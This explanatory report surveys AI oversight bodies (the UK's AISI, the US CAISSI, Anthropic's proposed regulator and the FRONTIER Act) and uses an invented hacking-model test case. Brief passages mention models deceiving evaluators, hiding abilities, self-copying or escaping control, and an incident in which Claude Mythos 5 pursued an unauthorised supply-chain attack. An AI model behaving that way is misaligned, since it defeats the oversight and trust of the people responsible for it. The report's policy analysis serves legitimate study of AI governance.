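# Institutions for AI oversight: which bodies are needed and how they should work together

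## What an AI oversight body does

AI oversight bodies are organisations that test AI models from outside the company that built them, set rules for those models, or step in when one is dangerous. Some are government offices, others are private firms or non-profits, and several of the most discussed are only proposals. Nearly all focus on frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) and frontier developers (the companies that train them).

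There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) to cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, would instead use scores on tests that the overseeing body chooses and keeps updating. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency, based on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can tell from its own accounts and training records whether Anthropic's rule covers it, whereas a rule based on scores requires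 someone to run the tests first. But Anthropic acknowledges that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense.

### Six functions

Oversight covers six jobs that are easy to run together. Outside AI, separate bodies often do them.

Measuring risk means finding out how dangerous something is. The US National Hurricane Center does this when it forecasts where a storm will land and how strong it will be, and it leaves evacuation orders to local officials. Oversight bodies measure AI risk with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists what these tests should look for: abilities that would help an attacker, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, weak safeguards, and signs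 that people could lose control of a system, for instance because it deceives its operators or copies itself. In pre-release testing, an outside body runs evaluations before the developer offers the model to customers.

Writing standards is a different kind of work. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the dimensions of shipping containers. It can't force companies to follow them, but companies have a financial reason to do so because a container that doesn't fit on ships is a bad investment. An AI standard might specify how to run a hacking test, so that results from two laboratories can be compared.

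An oversight body can also permit or block products. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If officials do nothing, a product that needs a permit stays off the market, while a product they only have the power to block goes on sale. A regulator that relies on blocking therefore ends up letting products through when it is short of staff or evidence.

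Enforcing means making people follow existing rules, as traffic police do when they catch speeding drivers. Under Anthropic's plan, an agency could seek fines from developers that skip required tests or fail to report incidents. The fines would be larger for repeat offenders and for companies with higher worldwide revenue.

After an air crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. Incident investigation of this kind depends on somebody reporting the incident. Anthropic proposes giving developers 15 days to report events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, found no effective system for reporting AI incidents in the UK. Even a good national system would miss some patterns, because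 no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify them all, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

The last function is coordinating other bodies. In American finance, the Financial Stability Oversight Council brings separate regulators together so that someone monitors the risks that fall between them. The June executive order created a need for similar coordination in AI. It made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency jointly responsible for designing a voluntary testing scheme, in consultation with the Commerce Department and several White House offices.

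### Who holds which functions

A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers it has, and also the document that grants them. Most mandates cover more than one function. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, makes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that an industry pays for it, it sets and enforces rules for its members, and a public agency (in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission) supervises it.

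A regulator in the full sense is a public body with legal power to make or apply binding rules and to penalise breaches. Most of the bodies that now test frontier models are testing institutes, a weaker kind of government body that evaluates models and gives advice but can't compel companies to do anything. Many people call them AI safety institutes, after the first one, the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under both names). The UK government described it as "not a regulator" in its founding document, gave it no responsibility for release decisions and did not intend it to declare any system safe.

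The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows the federal government's wider switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. CAISSI has three of the six functions. It leads unclassified evaluations of models that may threaten national security, helps industry write voluntary standards, and works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on testing methods. It also has the diplomatic task of guarding against what NIST calls burdensome foreign regulation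 of American technology. Its agreements with developers are voluntary.

Governments can leave measurement to independent evaluators, which are private or non-profit organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety claims. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) compares nine oversight regimes in high-risk industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's insides, and leave other work to a private market under public supervision. A coordinating body aligns the work of several regulators without replacing them.

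Much of the disagreement over AI oversight is about which functions to combine, not whether to have oversight at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both want outside evaluation, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a model, while Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government can block or reverse a release. Trump's executive order combines measurement with coordination but excludes permits, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores countries' AI policies, reserves its highest marks for a body with real independence and clear legal authority to investigate, fine and set standards. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body with almost none of this, which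 would read companies' answers about who controls their systems and announce whether the answers hold up.

There are reasonable arguments for and against letting testers block a product. A tester without that power has to persuade somebody who has it, which takes time. But a body that approves a product has a motive not to find fault with it later. This is why Congress separated American crash investigators from the aviation regulator in the 1970s, since the investigators sometimes have to blame the regulator.

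In federal countries, people also disagree about which level of government should hold the powers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would remove some or all of those rules, so states want to know what would replace them.

### Why AI strains ordinary regulation

A food inspectorate can compare thousands of businesses with one another, but an AI oversight body has only a handful of frontier developers to compare. When governments discussed model testing at a summit in November 2023, ten companies took part, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). With so few firms, most of the expertise sits with the companies under oversight. The UK government observed that year that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the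 companies, where no outsider could verify the results. This makes regulatory capture more likely, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported critics' related fear that the biggest developers already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups don't.

AI is also used across many sectors, while governments mostly divide regulation by sector, so that a medicines agency knows about drugs and a banking supervisor about banks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice among the areas where AI was already in use. A flaw in one model can affect all of these areas at once, but each regulator sees only the effects in its own sector.

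The hardest problem is probably that nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Engineers can calculate from drawings what load a bridge will bear, but developers have to train a model before they can find out its abilities. The Bletchley signatories accepted that frontier capabilities are "not fully understood" and so hard to predict. A test in which a model breaks into a network shows that it can, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or gave it too little time. The UK government acknowledged this gap when it set up AISI, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* raises the worse possibility that a model conceals abilities from its evaluators. Physical inspection also helps less than it does in other fields. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that inspectors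 can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, whereas frontier models are produced in data centres that outsiders can see little of.

AI models change faster than regulators and legislators usually act. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. It published the weights of both models, and no authority can recall a file that people everywhere have downloaded. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He also noted that Congress can take several years to act on anything. Hassabis wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter.

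However, rapid AI progress doesn't always favor regulating early. Amodei says a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought such laws were no longer enough.

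### From Bletchley to the three plans

Institutions for AI oversight are new. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. A smaller group of governments, without China, joined the ten companies in backing tests of models before and after release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the same week. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes it as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. AISI wrote after its first year that there was "no playbook" for such a body. At Seoul in May 2024 governments set up a network to link the institutes. During 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, while American states began to pass disclosure laws. In spring 2026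 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a frontier model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the US government, which had resisted regulation, began to intervene without a settled plan. Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. That month a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models for a time, and OpenAI then agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government had approved. By mid-July the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for outside oversight, all within about five weeks.

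Each plan borrows from an existing institution:

- Amodei took the aviation regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground.
- Hassabis took FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI took, among other models, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectorate for civilian nuclear energy.

According to Axios, all three agree that outsiders should test frontier models before public release, but they disagree on whether the government alone should make the final judgment.

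### A test case

An invented case can be used to compare these designs and their alternatives. A frontier developer submits a new model for testing 30 days before its planned release. On day 12, the testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks without human guidance. The developer replies that its safeguards are sufficient, and it wants to release on schedule.

The 30-day period is based on Hassabis's proposal for a review of up to 30 days before release and on the executive order, which offers the government voluntary access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. Hacking is also the danger with the most developed evidence.

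The case is awkward because the testers and the developer can both be right. The testers are describing what the model can do, while the developer is describing what customers could get it to do once filters refuse hacking requests and staff watch for suspicious accounts. Somebody has to test those safeguards in the remaining 18 days, and the UK government warned at the outset that evaluations may not be able to show that safeguards work. So the decision will probably be due before the evidence is complete. Any design has to settle who hears about the finding on day 12, who judges the safeguards, and who, if anyone, can order a delay. If the parties still disagree on day 30, the model stays off the market under a permit system, but the developer may release it under any other arrangement.

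## Government testing institutes without power over companies

Testing institutes, which can advise companies but not compel them, have spread widely. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides the UK that have set up something like AISI, often with British help.

### The case for having no powers

Supporters argue that a government can't write sensible rules for a technology it doesn't understand, so it should first hire people who can test it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, made this case in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describing the AI Security Institute as a way of building "scientific capability inside government". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need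 a regulator for frontier AI, but notes that people disagree about whether to create one soon, because safety standards and the science of AI risk are still young.

After its first year, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too immature for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. If that is still true, a body with the power to approve models would be granting approvals it couldn't justify.

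Another argument is that companies may share more with an institute that can't punish them. A developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes commercial secrets and risks an embarrassing finding. It will presumably do this more willingly if a bad result leads to a repair than if it leads to a fine. Some American evidence suggests that voluntary access can be extensive. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. This doesn't show that an enforcer would have received less, though, since a regulator with a legal right of access could demand the same versions.

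Supporters also value speed. A regulator usually has to publish its standards, consult on changes and defend its decisions in court, whereas an institute can replace a test as soon as it stops being informative. Within a year of its founding, AISI had extended its work on societal harms to cover criminal misuse and social destabilisation. An institute can also keep its methods secret, as the AI Safety Institute (2024) did so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. A regulator would find this harder, because a company could reasonably object to being fined for failing a secret test.

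AISI argues that testers should work for the state because government evaluators can draw on national security information that private ones don't have. Government evaluators also have no commercial stake in the result.

### How an institute tests a model

The process starts with an access agreement, which CAISI signs with each developer. The agreements it announced in May 2026 cover evaluations before and after release, joint research and testing in classified facilities. AISI also depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. It said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it picks those most likely to be dangerous, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible they will be to the public. AISI acknowledges that this could miss a risky system that isn't at the frontier.

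The developer then provides the model, usually through an interface like the one its customers use. With only that access, testers can't tell whether a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack lacks the skill or is blocked by a safeguard. They can measure the skill on a version with the safeguards off, and test the safeguards by trying to break them on the normal version. Documents about how the developer built and trained the model help testers spot gaps in their tests and check the company's claims, but they are also what a competitor would most like to steal. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), based on a series of workshops at the British defence think tank, matches types of access to closed models with the risks that each creates.

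AISI has described four main kinds of test:

- In automated tests, the model answers large sets of questions and a second AI model marks the answers, using a marking scheme written by experts. AISI checks the marks against those of human experts.
- In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these automatically.
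- In red teaming, specialists try to get the model's help with a crime or some other harmful task. They may follow a planned scenario or give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets.
- Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

Automated tests have the broadest coverage, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, because they don't resemble the way people use a model. Red teaming is more realistic but takes so much labour that testers usually try each scenario only once.

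AISI set out three tiers of testing to fit the time available before a release. The first is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a written report. If it turns up something worrying, testers move to a second tier, which adds manual work and some expert red teaming and takes another one to two weeks. The third tier, for large jumps in ability or alarming results, can take several weeks. AISI presented the tiers as an ideal it was working towards. It also recognised a weakness in them. If the automated tests wrongly clear a model, nobody runs the later tests that would have caught the problem. Outside evaluators also don't always get enough time for all three tiers. Some have had more than 20 working days before a release, others less than a week, and some no access at all.

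To avoid underestimating a model, AISI's staff rewrite prompts, give the model extra training and build software that lets it use tools or check its own work. They refine these methods on one set of tasks and test the model on another, because otherwise they could overestimate what it can do. They also try to match the test to the danger. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them.

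AISI gives its results directly to the developer as feedback, without guaranteeing their accuracy. The developer can then fix weaknesses before release. Officials also learn the results. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the American government who may join the evaluations and give feedback. The public sees much less. AISI publishes only some of its results and withholds anything proprietary or sensitive for national security. Its posts in October 2026 included an investigation of one of its own incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. CAISI has published nothing recently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes how it suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and how in August Congress began asking why.

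### AISI's mandate

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was set up to evaluate AI systems, research AI safety and exchange information with other governments, companies and academics. It had about two dozen researchers by February 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* counted more than 30 that May and announced an office in San Francisco. By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament.

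When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also changed the mandate, announcing that AISI would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. Bias had been part of AISI's work until then. In one early experiment, AISI asked a language model to advise an invented teenager who liked French and history. The model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. The government said in a letter about the change that work on bias would continue in its other programmes. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples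 of AISI's concerns. Its research on hacking had begun before the Bletchley summit, and its testing plans of February 2024 already covered chemical and biological dangers, so the change narrowed AISI's work more than it redirected it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed AISI. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy (*Machinery of Government changes*). In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake that would take up time and scatter expertise.

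No act of Parliament sets out AISI's tasks or gives it a right to see a model, so ministers were able to narrow its remit and move it between departments by announcement. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants to turn AISI into a regulator, says the government promised in its response to an official plan for AI to put AISI on a statutory footing. That hadn't happened by autumn 2026. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

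The next day Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The administration then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is more than half of a 30-day review. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)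 confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. Because the request came from another government, AISI's good relations with the developers gave it little protection.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government has proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, the government would no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill, although enforcing the law against a company with few staff or assets in Britain could be difficult.

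### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as AISI. It was smaller, with around a dozen staff in 2024, and it worked more on writing guidelines because it was part of NIST, a standards agency. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. That August, the American institute signed its first agreements with developers, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

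The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose when it renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Under Biden, companies had promised to share details of their models and follow his administration's guidelines on testing and transparency. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the purposes of these agreements include voluntary product improvements by companies and a clear view of "the state of international AI competition".

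CAISI's mandate combines two jobs that could conflict. It helps American companies with best practice and foreign rules, and it also looks for dangers in their products. The same officials might do both well, but a developer can reasonably expect them to be sympathetic. CAISI was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026 but gained no legal power over companies, and its staff now report informally to a White House office.

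### How other countries' institutes differ

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI in general, and none could regulate. Their work centred on evaluation, which supported research, standards, and cooperation between governments, industry and society. Elsewhere, Araujo and colleagues found bodies that only partly resembled these institutes. The table shows the British and American institutes as they are now and the others as they were in 2024.

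| Body | Host | Main tasks | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Cabinet Office | Testing, research | None |
| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department | Testing, voluntary standards | None |
| AISI (Japan) | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Testing, standards | None |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | Designated by the Infocomm Media Development Authority | Research | None reported |
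| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Testing, codes of practice, regulation | Binding rules |
| AI Safety Network (China) | No clear government host | Unclear | None reported |

Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, which was cheaper than founding an institute but made it hard to tell how much had changed. The Chinese network brought several organisations together with little government involvement, and Araujo and colleagues couldn't establish whether its listed projects were its own or work the members would have done anyway. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit that evaluates models and works with the institutes abroad, but it is the real exception because it also regulates the European AI market. A company that disagrees with the office is therefore dealing with a body that can enforce rules against it.

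Araujo and colleagues also raised the possibility of a second wave of institutes that would promote innovation alongside safety, though they had too little information to analyse it. They suggested that France might start this wave at its 2025 summit and that it could appeal to developing countries. In India, for instance, the debate was largely about AI in health, education and agriculture. They did not foresee how much the first-wave institutes would change. The American institute now has "innovation" in its name and the British one has "security". Cooperation has also become less dependable, since the two governments that agreed in 2024 to share access to models disagreed about access two years later.

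The British and American institutes still lack regulatory power. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that working closely with companies is productive but may compromise an institute's impartiality, and this criticism has also persisted. Other critics said that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies, and that they specialised too narrowly and neglected subjects such as fairness. The criticism about narrowness became more apt when Britain decided to drop bias as a subject.

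### Whether advice is enough

One objection to these institutes is that developers can ignore their advice. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it listed in British oversight included the lack of a legal right to see models and of any power to restrict or halt their use.

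Defenders reply that the institute's job is to inform people who do have power. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes findings that routinely go to companies, national security partners and other governments, and that help developers decide what to release. There is evidence that companies listen, at least about defects they can fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers have good reason to want to know about these vulnerabilities, because attackers might otherwise find them and repairs cost little.

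But following a finding that calls for a long delay could cost the developer a great deal of money, so the response depends on whether anyone in government can act. In the United States, someone at least sometimes can. The Commerce Department's June order restricting foreign access took two Anthropic models off the market for a time without involving an AI regulator. Britain is in a weaker position. It has no law on frontier AI, so even a well-informed minister may only be able to pass the information on. The committee also noted that most of the companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

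Critics and supporters are partly arguing about different powers. AISI's doubts about certification are a good reason not to base permits on its tests, but a much weaker reason for keeping access voluntary, because a legal right to examine a model doesn't require anyone to declare it safe. Parliament could give AISI that right and leave the power to stop a release with ministers. If companies then began to hand over only what the law required, AISI might lose some of the candour that supporters value.

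### The test case

In the test case, the developer has at least submitted its model. The finding on day 12 fits AISI's timetable, with automated tests flagging the problem in the first week and specialists confirming it in the second. The testers tell the developer, and they can also alert the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain or the agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce in the United States.

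The developer's reply is about its safeguards, so the testers test those next. This work belongs to AISI's third tier, which can take several weeks, and only 18 days remain. In that time the testers could probably break some safeguards, or try seriously and fail, but they might not finish a full assessment. The institute can then give its opinion, but the developer decides, and if it still disagrees on day 30 it can release the model on schedule.

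The developer might delay the release, especially if the testers had shown it a working attack. The institute could publish its finding to increase the pressure, but details of how the model breaks into networks might help criminals, and the developer could refuse to submit its next model. Ministers could appeal to the company directly. Narayan's advice to developers in October was "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". An American administration could also look for another legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June. For now, a British minister dealing with an American developer would have to rely on it to follow the advice voluntarily.

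## A public regulator that can block a model

A regulator with legal power over releases would not depend on a developer's goodwill. Calls for one grew during 2026, many of them from outside the industry. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations. They asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when disclosure is voluntary. The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic, a company that the regulator would oversee. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, is written mainly for the American federal government.

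### The case for binding power

In his June essay, Amodei gives two reasons why regulating a new technology is hard. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and this is a reason to wait. But waiting is dangerous because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Claude Mythos Preview changed how Amodei weighed these concerns. His company, Anthropic, says the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Legislators can write a much more precise rule about a danger that testers have demonstrated than about one that researchers only expect.

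Competition is another reason to want binding rules. A developer that holds back a risky model loses sales to rivals that release theirs. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. A rule that applies to every frontier developer means a cautious one loses fewer sales, at least to rivals within the regulator's reach.

The Commerce Department's June order on foreign access also showed that the American government will block models even without a law designed for that purpose. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department used its export control powers within days of Claude Fable 5's release, after reports that people could override the model's safeguards, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Export controls are poorly suited to this because they govern who may use a technology, not whether it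 is safe for anyone.

By October the administration had a more regular process but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this process a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer can't easily challenge a decision if it doesn't know the criteria. So if the United States doesn't create a regulator with a published mandate, officials may block models anyway, under whatever laws are available.

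### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic combines its computing threshold with a test of company size, which a developer can meet through either revenue or research spending. A well-funded laboratory with no customers would therefore still have to comply. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

The obligations focus on four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or amplify the other three. Bias, job losses and most fraud are not on the list. Amodei wants the government's blocking power limited to these four risks, with protection against political favouritism, so that officials couldn't block a model because they disliked its answers.

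Anthropic points to California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, for the meaning of "catastrophic". A bill the company proposed in October sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*.

Developers would have to publish three kinds of document. A safety framework explains how the company evaluates the four risks and decides what to release, and names the officer responsible. A system card accompanies any model that is materially more capable than the company's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A risk report, due at least every six months, assesses the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, and must cover models the company uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Anthropic's standard for these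 reports is that someone who reads only the public version should reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions, and then publish a review stating where it disagrees with the company. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. Developers would also have to guard against theft, including through regular attempts to break into their own systems, and give employees anonymous channels for raising concerns. Each year they would certify that they had followed their own safety framework, and the law would punish intentionally false or materially misleading statements about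 compliance.

The fines for skipping tests or hiding incidents would apply whatever else a legislature decided. On the power to block models, Anthropic offers a menu of options and says that policymakers could start with a light version. In the main option, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required documents and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
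- The evaluator had too little time or access to do a proper job.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, or bar the developer from releasing more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

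Anthropic also lists ways to stop the agency from overreaching. Legislators could require it to go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. They could make it treat equally capable models alike, and could let developers appeal quickly. The most consequential limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If its scientists believed a model was dangerous but the evaluator and the developer both disagreed, the agency could not act as long as the evaluation was properly done.

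That limit makes more sense if the main worry is a government misusing its power than if it is a missed danger. The 90-minute order shows why an AI company might worry about such misuse. Legislators can choose any combination of the optional safeguards, so two countries could both adopt Anthropic's framework and end up with very different regulators.

### What Amodei added in November

The June plan was mostly about models that companies release. In September Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation. Two of them, risk assessments and outside testing, were already in the June plan. The other three were embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

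Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

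These additions fill a gap, because a regulator that controls only releases has no power over a model that stays inside the company, where it might write code for its successor or escape its operators' control. But they also make the regulator's job much harder. It would need to know about training runs while they were happening, and to judge what counts as a "much stronger" model before anyone had fully tested it.

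*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that unregulated competition is likely to produce bad outcomes, but points out that Amodei called for everyone to slow down when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit could help Anthropic keep its lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

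Karpf's objection is a good reason for Congress not to copy Anthropic's text. It is a weaker argument against letting a regulator block a model, because organisations with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success also support that power. Several of the American alternatives would regulate Anthropic in ways it did not choose.

### Competing American designs

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill came only seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) notes that four of the bill's six sponsors sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two House committees that will consider it.

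The July text sorts developers into tiers. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold, must publish a report on the model by the time they release it. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to the police if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must hire a government-licensed verifier.

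A developer that breaks the reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so one lasting a year could cost up to $365 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, as could state attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports.

The FRONTIER Act would treat a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would disqualify a less useful one. The bill would also let officials raise the computing threshold by regulation, but it gives them no power to lower it. If dangerous models come to need less computing, the Act would gradually cover fewer of them, and only Congress could correct this.

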